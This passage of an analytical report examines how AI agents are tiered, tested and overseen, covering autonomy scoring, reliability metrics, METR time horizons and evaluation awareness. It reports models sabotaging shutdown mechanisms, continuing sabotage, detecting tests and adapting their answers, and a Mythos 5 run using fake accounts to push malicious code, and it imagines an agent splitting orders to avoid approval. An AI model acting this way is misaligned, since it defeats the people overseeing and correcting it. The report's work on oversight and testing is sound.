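apart from a provision for borderline agents at L3 and L4.

As in NIST's ARIA examples, a system's worst score decides its tier. One of the paper's examples is a decision-support tool that handles regulated data, such as medical records. It scores 3 for data sensitivity, which puts it in the top tier even though its average score is only 1.42.

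The disadvantage is that a single doubtful reading can change the result. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, but an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving one on each of the 12 dimensions. If the errors are independent, the assessor will put the agent in the top tier with probability $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%. Two such assessors would disagree about half the time. Clearer definitions would reduce this disagreement more than a better formula would.

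### The $500 agent and two assessors

The purchasing agent places 400 orders a month. Of these, 380 are below the limit and average $120, while the other 20 average $2,000. A clerk approves the large orders and looks through the small ones on Fridays. Two assessors grade the agent with the same copy of ARC:

| Item | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| User's role | L4, because a clerk approves risky orders | L5, because the clerk only observes 95% of orders |
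| Autonomy | 2, because the clerk can step in | 3, because nobody watches small orders as they happen |
| Action authority | 2, because the limit means its authority isn't "full" | 3, because it completes most purchases itself |
| Reversibility | 1, because the shop can return the goods | 2, because some suppliers charge for returns |
| Result | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |

Two careful assessors could grade an agent that buys printer paper differently. ARC gives a high score for action authority to "full transaction execution authority", and "full" could refer to the size of the transactions or to carrying one out from start to finish. On the first reading, the agent gets a lower grade, which leads to measures such as a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. On the second, it gets a higher grade, which leads to third-party validation and possibly board approval. Those controls seem excessive for such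 small purchases.

The difference between the two grades would matter less under Berkeley's profile, which calls for enhanced oversight at both L4 and L5. But a third assessor might choose L3, as Liu and colleagues do for most agents that make purchases and payments, and the enhanced oversight would then not apply.

The scoring is hard to apply, even in Liu and colleagues' own examples. They give these transaction agents a 1 for action authority, although the rubric describes a 1 as "read-only or advisory". By that wording, an agent that executes payments should get a 3 and move from Tier 2 to Tier 3. The refund agent is also hard to place because it pays claims, like their Tier 2 transaction agents, and resolves customers' complaints by itself, like their Tier 3 autonomous agents.

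An OCC examiner would presumably start with the possible losses. If the agent spent the full $500 on each of its 380 small orders, it would spend $190,000 a month without anyone's approval. A monthly spending cap would reduce that risk considerably, but the agent would still be at L4.

### Permitted and actual autonomy

A level like L4 describes an arrangement between a person and an agent. The retailer could raise the limit from $500 to $5,000, and if no order were ever that large, the clerk would have nothing to approve. The clerk would still nominally be an approver, and the agent would still be at L4. The agent could also become more independent without any change to the rules if the clerk got busy and began approving large orders without reading them.

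The agent's behaviour may matter too. If it needs $900 of boxes and places two orders of $450, it stays within the limit but avoids the approval that the limit was meant to ensure. The level doesn't measure whether the agent can think of this or how often it would do it. The retailer could get better evidence by checking the logs for pairs of orders to one supplier on the same day.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *Separating Capability from Permission* by grading an agent twice. At ExxonMobil, where they work, reviewers first grade what an agent can do, from C1 to C5. This grade sets a ceiling on what the company may allow, from A1 to A5. The reviewers then lower the permitted level if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person starts every task, the team has to redesign the application. The purchasing agent might be at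 C4, able to pursue an open-ended goal over many steps, but have permission only for A3, where a person supervises its work.

With two grades, a reviewer can see that an agent at C4 with permission for A3 could do more than it is supposed to, which a single level would not show. How much this matters depends on how the company enforces the permission, which the grades don't record. If the $500 limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent may ignore it or lose track of it, but if the payment system requires the clerk's code for larger orders, it will reject any that the agent places without one.

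*Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal paper, criticises regulators for treating autonomy as a matter of degree at all. It argues that they should instead audit the developer's decisions about which functions an agent may call, which systems it can reach and how tightly the software confines it. These decisions are sensible to audit, and a reviewer can check most of them by reading settings. This approach would be less practical for a board that oversees 300 agents and must decide which to review first.

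A company could also grade an agent's reach separately from its autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator. It has a lot of autonomy but little agency, by which they mean the capacity to act. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses separate five-level scales for the two and counts reversibility as part of agency. A clerk's approval doesn't make a purchase easier to undo. For example, the shop can't return 10,000 boxes printed with its name.

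### Checking whether the levels work

Someone who wants to rely on a level needs to know whether different assessors would assign the same one, and whether agents at higher levels cause more problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and can vary with users' interpretations. Their scores for seven types of agent are illustrative, and they didn't have several assessors grade the same system. Zheng and colleagues make consistency between reviewers a design principle. They demonstrate their method on a data engineering agent in use at ExxonMobil, but a demonstration on one agent isn't enough to establish how often reviewers would agree.

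A study of agreement would be fairly cheap. Suppose two assessors independently grade 100 agents, each puts 60 in the top tier, and they agree on 70 agents. That sounds decent, but they would agree on about 52 by chance, since $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.38.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.38, how much oversight a company's agent gets would often depend on which assessor the company chose.

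It is harder to establish whether levels predict incidents. A researcher could count wrong purchases per thousand orders at each level, but higher levels are supposed to bring stronger safeguards. If those safeguards worked perfectly, agents at L5 might have no more incidents than agents at L2, and the levels would look useless even though they had led to the safeguards that prevented the incidents. The researcher would have to compare agents at different levels with the same safeguards, or count the near misses that the safeguards caught.

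The grades also go out of date. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that an agent's risk changes with its underlying model, tools, credentials and surroundings. Liu and colleagues describe ARC as a snapshot and recommend repeating it after significant changes. If a vendor updates an agent's model every few weeks, that could mean repeating the assessment almost continuously, or agreeing in advance which updates are too small to require a new one.

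### Measuring agency directly

Existing agent benchmarks are a poor substitute for an assessor's judgement, according to *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025). The paper argues that benchmarks of reasoning, tool use and task completion mix up intelligence with agency, which it treats as a separate property. For example, a test might require purchasing agents to order boxes without giving the size. One agent might guess correctly and pass, while another stops to ask, gets no reply because the test has no clerk, and fails. The first agent would appear more capable, but it may only be more willing to proceed without a person.

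Feng and colleagues also want separate measurements. They suggest letting a user work with the agent during tests, so that an evaluator can see how much involvement the agent seeks. In the box test, the second agent would then get its answer and probably pass, and the evaluator would record one request for help.

Boddy and Joseph divide agency into three dimensions: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks. They propose measuring each inside the model with a probe, a simple statistical tool that reads a property from the model's internal activity. A developer could then turn the property up or down by changing that activity:

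$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_d\, v_{d,\ell}.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the model's internal activity at layer $\ell$, $v_{d,\ell}$ is the direction associated with dimension $d$, and $\alpha_d$ is the size of the adjustment. A regulator could set a ceiling on each dimension, and an insurer could base its premium on the readings.

Boddy and Joseph are right that a completion score alone doesn't show how independent an agent is. Their remedy is much less certain. They say it still needs empirical validation, and they base their argument partly on earlier work in which researchers read and adjusted a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and income. Goal persistence may have no comparably clear internal direction. It may also be hard to separate from competence, since an agent that gives up at the first locked web page will complete few long tasks. The retailer also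 couldn't use the method unless its vendor gave it access to the model's internals.

NIST has begun to develop measurements for agents too. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and by April its related work covered agents' identities and permissions, as well as additions to its cybersecurity guidance. NIST's webinar slides, *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, describe a more experimental project. Its "probes", which are unrelated to Boddy and Joseph's, are automated checks on a research agent's output. A language model compares each cited claim with its source to check whether the source supports the claim, whether the agent left out important qualifications, and whether the evidence is strong enough for a claim that broad.

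NIST has published the code, so other teams can inspect and reuse the checks. The probes measure how well an agent supports its claims, so an agent would get the same result whether it worked alone or consulted someone at every step. The same approach could still help supervise the purchasing agent, for instance by checking each order against the stock records before it goes out.

### The Stanford criticism and the profile's stated limits

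Even a correct autonomy level is of little use if the safeguards attached to it don't work. *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a March 2026 critique from Stanford Law School, calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents but argues that its controls assume the conditions they are supposed to secure.

The first objection is to human checkpoints. The profile suggests pausing an agent after it has run unsupervised for a certain time or made a certain number of calls to other software. According to the critique, an agent can search, decide, delegate and act in one continuous run, so it may make the important decisions before the pause. If the purchasing agent had to pause after every 50 calls, it could have ordered the wrong boxes by the tenth call.

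Emergency shutdown raises a similar problem. The profile recommends safeguards to stop agents from circumventing a shutdown, and cites tests in which models sabotaged the mechanism 79 times out of 100. But according to the critique, the profile doesn't explain how to protect the mechanism from such an agent. Switching off one agent doesn't stop other agents it has already delegated work to. In the retailer's case, a shutdown wouldn't cancel orders that suppliers had already received.

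The critique's last objection is to permissions that a company fixes in advance, although, according to the profile, an agent's scope can grow or shrink as it works. The critique's author prefers controls that check each action before it happens, including human approval for sensitive actions and a dry run that compares intended actions with approved ones. The author also promotes a rival catalogue of 48 controls, so the comparison warrants some caution.

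The objection to shutdown seems the strongest, because naming the danger doesn't defend against it. The objection about checkpoints is overstated because, according to PPC Land, the profile also calls for checking an agent's plans before it carries them out, and for strict outside limits on agents whose reasoning people can't follow well enough. The critique's alternatives also depend on assumptions. The $500 limit is the kind of advance approval the critique recommends, but the agent can avoid it by placing two $450 orders unless somebody has thought to add up related orders.

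Madkour and colleagues concede much of this in the profile's discussion of its limits. They write that people define and apply the categories for agents inconsistently, that frameworks centred on models may be insufficient for systems of agents, and that many techniques for measuring risk are underdeveloped, especially for deception and emergent behaviour. They also warn that agents may do too much, too fast, for people to review their work directly. They were therefore aware of the problem, but acknowledging it doesn't strengthen the profile's safeguards.

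The profile's fallback is to treat sufficiently capable agents as untrusted, without assuming bad intentions. The retailer could apply this to its purchasing agent by giving it a payment card with a monthly limit that the bank enforces. The limit would hold whether the assessors had rated the agent L3 or L5, even if the agent tried to get around it.

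## How reliably agents complete tasks, and how long the tasks can be

An autonomy level does not measure how often an agent gets its work right, and there is little official guidance on how to test this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left agentic evaluations out of its July 2026 guidance because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the set-up of the sealed test environment. It refers evaluators to four other documents, including NIST's AI 800-2 draft, which covers agents only through automated benchmarks. The Network's guidance also leaves out propensity evaluations and suggests no further reading on them.

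The Network's list also includes *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the Princeton comment on NIST's draft. The paper measures how reliably agents do a task. METR, which wrote another of the four documents, separately measures the length of tasks that agents can complete.

### The Princeton metrics

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers define reliability in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control. They found four recurring concerns (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and wrote twelve metrics for them. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

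Outcome consistency is high if an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. If there are $n$ tasks and the agent succeeds in a share $s_i$ of its runs at task $i$, the metric works out as

$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(1 - s_i).$$

A task that the agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, and a task that it solves half the time counts as 0.

Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If the refund agent settles 80% of claims correctly with the original wording and 68% after rewording, it scores 0.85. The metric compares only overall accuracy, so an agent that solved a different 80% after the rewording would still score 1.

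To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded, then calculate a Brier score. They count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, square the difference between that number and the agent's confidence, and subtract the average of the squares from 1. If the agent is 90% confident, the squared difference is 0.01 when it succeeded and 0.81 when it failed.

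Compliance, one of the two safety metrics, is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a set of rules, such as checking a customer's identity. The other metric weights each violation by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 5 of 100 conversations. Four violations are trivial and score 0.25 each, and the fifth, sending a customer's bank details to a stranger, scores 1. The average severity is 0.4, so the combined safety score is $1 - 0.05 \times 0.4$, or 0.98, which is close to the maximum of 1 despite the leak. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but their safety score is itself an average and can hide them too.

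### Two agents that both score 70%

Suppose the retailer tests two agents on the same 100 false claims, and each refuses 70. The steady agent refuses the same 70 every time, while the erratic agent has a 70% chance of refusing any given claim, regardless of whether it refused that claim before.

The retailer then runs the test five times. The steady agent refuses the same 70 claims on every run. The erratic agent still averages 70%, but it refuses a given claim all five times with probability $0.7^5$, or about 0.168, so it gets only about 17 of the 100 claims right all five times.

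The difference matters when a fraudster can repeat a false claim. Five attempts will get money out of the erratic agent at least once with probability $1 - 0.168$, or about 83%. Against the steady agent, the chance stays at 30% however often the fraudster tries. The retailer can also look for a pattern in the steady agent's 30 mistakes, whereas the erratic agent's mistakes have none. If the steady agent's mistakes all involve orders that arrived in two parcels, the retailer can send those claims to a clerk.

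Voting can improve the erratic agent's results, though, but not the steady agent's. If the retailer ran the erratic agent five times on each claim and took the majority decision before paying anything, it would refuse about 84% of the false claims. This works for a yes-or-no decision that the software can hold back until the vote, but not for an agent that sends emails or moves money as it goes.

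Outcome consistency is 1 for the steady agent and $1 - 4 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.16$ for the erratic one. With only five runs, however, the erratic agent would score about 0.33 on average, because chance makes its results on some claims look more consistent than they are. Even an agent that tossed a coin would average 0.2. An evaluator comparing consistency scores should therefore check that they come from the same number of runs.

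### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

The March comment to NIST drew on 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The version that Rabanser and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It also corrects a mistake that readers of an earlier draft had found in the calculation of outcome consistency.

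The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings of it. In separate runs, they gave the agents' tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the names and formats of the data the tools returned. They set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, which means that much of the remaining variation came from causes such as rounding and the load on the provider's servers. The agents might well have varied more at ordinary temperature settings.

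Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

- Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.
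- Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.
- Calibration, the match between confidence and success rate, improved noticeably. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.
- Recent models broke fewer rules, and most of the violations were of low or moderate severity.

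An agent can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. If it reports 70% confidence on every claim and is right 70% of the time, the retailer can't use that confidence to decide which claims a clerk should check.

The gap between accuracy and reliability partly depends on how the researchers built the overall score, since a ten-point rise in an average of several metrics needn't mean the same as a ten-point rise in accuracy. The metrics also depend on accuracy more than the paper suggests. An agent that solves every task can't be inconsistent. An agent that always says it is 95% sure and is right 95% of the time gets a higher Brier score (0.95) than one that always says 70% and is right 70% of the time (0.79), although neither can tell which of its answers are wrong. When accuracy is already high, further gains should therefore raise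 reliability automatically, which makes the small improvement in reliability somewhat more worrying.

So far the evidence comes from only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. By December 2026, the newest models in the study were several months behind the leading ones. The study is good evidence that a buyer shouldn't infer reliability from accuracy, but weaker evidence of how reliable any current agent is.

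### What the researchers asked of NIST

The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* asks NIST to add reliability to all three stages of its guidance. Evaluators would make reliability an objective, require repeated runs, and choose benchmarks that let them reword tasks and inject faults. They would also record the agent's confidence, a step missing from the draft, according to the comment. Their reports would score each of the four groups separately and include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the averages.

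AI 800-2 is apparently still a draft, so it's unclear whether NIST will adopt any of this. The draft already treats worst-case measurement as an emerging practice. The Network's reference to the study gives the metrics some official recognition but doesn't oblige anyone to use them.

### Wrong answer keys

τ-bench originally had 50 tasks about airline customers. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, according to Rabanser and colleagues, who therefore used only the other 26. Their comparison of the full and corrected sets shows what such errors do to a result. Accuracy rose significantly once the faulty tasks were gone, and predictability improved for almost every agent. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

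Suppose, for example, that the answer key is wrong for 10 of the retailer's 100 test claims, and an agent decides all 100 correctly with complete confidence. It scores 90% and appears overconfident, because it was certain about the 10 answers marked wrong. But the same 10 are marked wrong on every run, so its consistency score is still a perfect 1. Errors in the answer key therefore can't be detected by measuring consistency or adding runs.

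Faulty tasks also limit how reliable an agent can appear. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, no agent can score 99%, so an evaluator can't use the benchmark to check whether an agent meets a 99% requirement. A shop that wants its agent to make no more than one mistake in 100 claims first has to make sure that its staff recorded the right decision in more than 99 of every 100 test claims.

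Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of each task, with renamed fields, reordered data or injected faults, partly to make it harder for agents to look up the answers online. They also recommend repeating the tests over time, since databases and software change after an agent goes into use.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time. The length of a task is how long a human expert takes to complete it.

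METR assembled tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The current version of its method uses 228 tasks. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they could, and took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. It then runs an agent on each task six times, with limits on tokens and time. People review the runs that look like cheating.

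Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, the curve is

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1 - p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

$\alpha$ reflects how able the agent is, and $\beta$ how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when the right side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. If $\alpha$ is 5.53 and $\beta$ is 0.7, the 50% horizon is about four hours, but the 80% horizon is one hour and the 99% horizon is about two and a half minutes.

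An agent with a "four-hour horizon" might be dependable only on very short tasks. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Repeating a short task also doesn't make it a long one. If a clerk needs five minutes for a refund claim, 400 claims take about 33 hours, but METR counts this as a five-minute task done 400 times. The steps in a long task depend on each other, as in finding a fault in a complicated program where every repair exposes another problem.

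The 50% success rate also combines the behavior of both kinds of agent in the refund example. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's curve alone doesn't show which tasks belong to which group.

### Estimates and the shortage of long tasks

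Horizons grew quickly in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about five hours half the time, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. It cites The Information and gives no margin of error.

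The margins of error can be very wide. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, or about 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at November's pace. Two models released a year apart could therefore have overlapping intervals.

The main cause was a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported in a research note that none of the tasks lasted more than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned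 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. If four engineers each spend 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, timing that task costs $16,000, and METR gets no usable time from anyone who fails. Thirty such tasks would cost $480,000. An expert can estimate how long a task would take instead, but then the longest tasks have the least certain lengths, and measurements of the newest models depend most on those tasks.

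On 20 November, METR released a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Their lengths are again estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

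METR has also had to rely on other evidence. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where a program or a clear rule can check the result. It based this mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Another team would find it hard to reproduce a judgement based on one task and a developer's answers, though these may be enough for an expert to form an opinion.

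### Are the hours meaningful?

Some critics accept METR's trend but question its units. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced $\log_2 t$ in the equation with a flexible function fitted to the data. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

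Their version also predicted held-out results better. It mostly affects how people should read the history of the trend, because the leading models passed the flat stretch some time ago. But nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks that take weeks. To help readers notice such stretches, Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing plots of task length against difficulty alongside the horizons.

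The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's value because it had no valid measurements from its contractors. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler, carried this uncertainty through to the final estimates. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. According to METR, its contractors probably take longer than an expert doing the same work in their own job, because they don't know the project as an employee would. This would make the horizons too long.

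Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. A forum post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR's model ignores this variation. For example, suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task, but a 97% chance on the easier half of one-hour tasks and a 35% chance on the harder half. Its average success rate is then 66%. METR's curve is fitted to results from easy and hard tasks together, so it already includes some of this effect. How much error remains depends on whether the curve has the right shape, and Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that parts of it don't. The post still finds a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to METR's.

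The growth rate is therefore much more certain than any single model's horizon. A regulator could reasonably use the trend to plan how often to test models, but should be wary of a rule that depends on whether one model's horizon is 20 hours or 40.

### Clean tasks and real work

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, compares projected horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models in September, Naam reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work. OpenAI's estimate is therefore about 12 minutes.

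Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores from another index into METR's units, so it isn't a METR measurement, and the conversion could be wrong. But even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, the remaining gap would be more than tenfold. Naam also addresses the objection that some of the in-house tasks were impossible, which would shorten the horizon for reasons unrelated to the models.

METR has never claimed that its horizons apply to all work. In its FAQ, it says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting a program score it. It also expects horizons in different fields to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR thus rebuts the charge that it misled anyone, but it also concedes that a company can't use a software horizon to predict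 how an agent will perform on the company's own work.

The November tests included work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed. The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), although the two models in the title lead Epoch's general capability index.

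Despite these results, the longer horizons can still reflect real progress. An agent that can do a week of programming has an ability that its predecessors lacked, and an attacker could use it.

### Either measure as a framework metric

The Princeton metrics suit NIST's framework well. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for its other trustworthy characteristics, and MEASURE 2.5 calls for organisations to demonstrate both. The retailer could measure consistency and prompt robustness in 4,000 conversations by running its own 400 false claims five times and adding five rewordings of each. It could then require a minimum score before ending the agent's trial, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest, and a higher one before removing the clerks, though it would have to choose the minimum itself.

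It would also have to measure accuracy separately. An agent that pays every claim, however the claim is worded, is perfectly consistent even when it should reject the claim. The metrics also leave out deliberate attacks, because Rabanser and colleagues study ordinary variation and accidental faults. Their scope includes a customer who rewords a request by chance, but not a fraudster who keeps rewording it until the agent approves it.

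The time horizon is of little use to the retailer, whose claims take a clerk five minutes each, but it is more useful to a developer. The EU code lists long-term planning and autonomous operation among the capabilities to consider, and a developer could define one of its risk tiers as "a 50% horizon of 24 hours or more on software tasks". This would be more precise than a tier based on "advanced autonomy", and outsiders could understand it. But the interval for Opus 4.6 includes values on both sides of 24 hours, so the developer couldn't have said whether the model had reached that tier. A cautious developer would act when the upper end of the interval reached 24 hours, while one in a hurry would wait until the estimate itself did.

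The frequency of measurement would also matter. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, so a figure from one annual audit would be badly out of date by the next. A horizon also measures only what an agent can finish when given a task. Two agents that can work through a 40-hour programming project could have the same horizon even if only one of them would stop and ask before deleting a customer's database.

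## Whether a test shows how an agent will act outside it

Among agents that can delete a customer's database, one may never do it, another may do it whenever it runs short of disk space, and a third may do it once in ten thousand jobs. A capability test can't distinguish these agents because they differ in propensity. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, which describes tests of three Claude models, calls evaluations for misalignment "nascent". These evaluations are meant to determine whether a model will misbehave, which is harder than finding out whether it could.

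The retailer's purchasing agent, for example, could avoid the clerk's approval by splitting a $900 order in two. The team can find out whether the agent is able to do this by telling it to, and one success is enough. But to find out whether the agent would do it unasked, the team has to set up a situation in which splitting an order would be convenient, without mentioning splitting, and watch what the agent does.

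If the agent seriously misuses its authority in one order out of 2,000, a test with 200 orders has about a 10% chance of including a case, but at 400 orders a month the shop should expect two or three cases a year. The misuse may also occur only under certain conditions, such as an absent clerk, a deadline and a supplier about to run out of stock. Six yes-or-no conditions like these can combine in 64 ways. Testing each combination 50 times would take 3,200 orders and would cover only the conditions the team had thought of.

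Results also depend on the model version. In tests by UK AISI, Claude Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to do this. The institute says it tested only a limited number of scenarios and the models may have detected that they were being evaluated.

### How often models suspect a test

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Developers call this evaluation awareness. A model can recognise a test from inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses. For example, a purchasing agent might notice that the supplier's catalogue has only four products, or that every order number is 12345.

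In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces as it works, that evaluators were reading it.

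A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's November assessment of Mythos 5.2, which used a narrower definition. After an automated audit of the model's behaviour, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

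An earlier figure, 29%, was defined differently again. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, gives it as the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

| Model | What the evaluator counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, UK AISI's test | Runs in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated | 96% |
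| Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audit | Transcripts in which internal readings tied test awareness to a choice | 43% |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's audit | Transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test | 29% |

The first two rows describe the same model, so the gap between them must come from the scenarios, the definitions or the pre-release version that UK AISI tested. The column isn't reliable evidence of a trend. The rise from 32% to 43% among recent Claude models is better evidence, because Anthropic reports those figures on the same scale.

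Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests also misses some cases. Anthropic found in June that Mythos 5 often recognised a test or reasoned about being graded without putting it into words.

### What awareness implies about behaviour

Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which a model takes the situation for a test, $r_1$ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and $r_0$ its rate in the others. The evaluator observes

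$$q = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_0 \le \frac{q}{1-a}.$$

If real work rarely looks like a test, the retailer mainly needs to know $r_0$, the agent's rate of misbehavior when it suspects nothing. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 1% of test runs. If $a$ is 43%, $r_0$ could be anything from zero to about 1.8%. If $a$ is 96%, it could be as high as 25%. The published 43% and 96% aren't direct estimates of $a$, because neither counts the runs in which a model concluded that it was in a test, but the example shows how quickly a low rate of misbehavior in tests becomes less reassuring as awareness becomes more common. The example also assumes that the runs in which the agent suspects nothing resemble real work, but those may be the runs in which nothing gave it a reason to misbehave.

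The formula allows for misbehaviour to be more common when a model suspects it is being tested, and some evidence suggests that this happens. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

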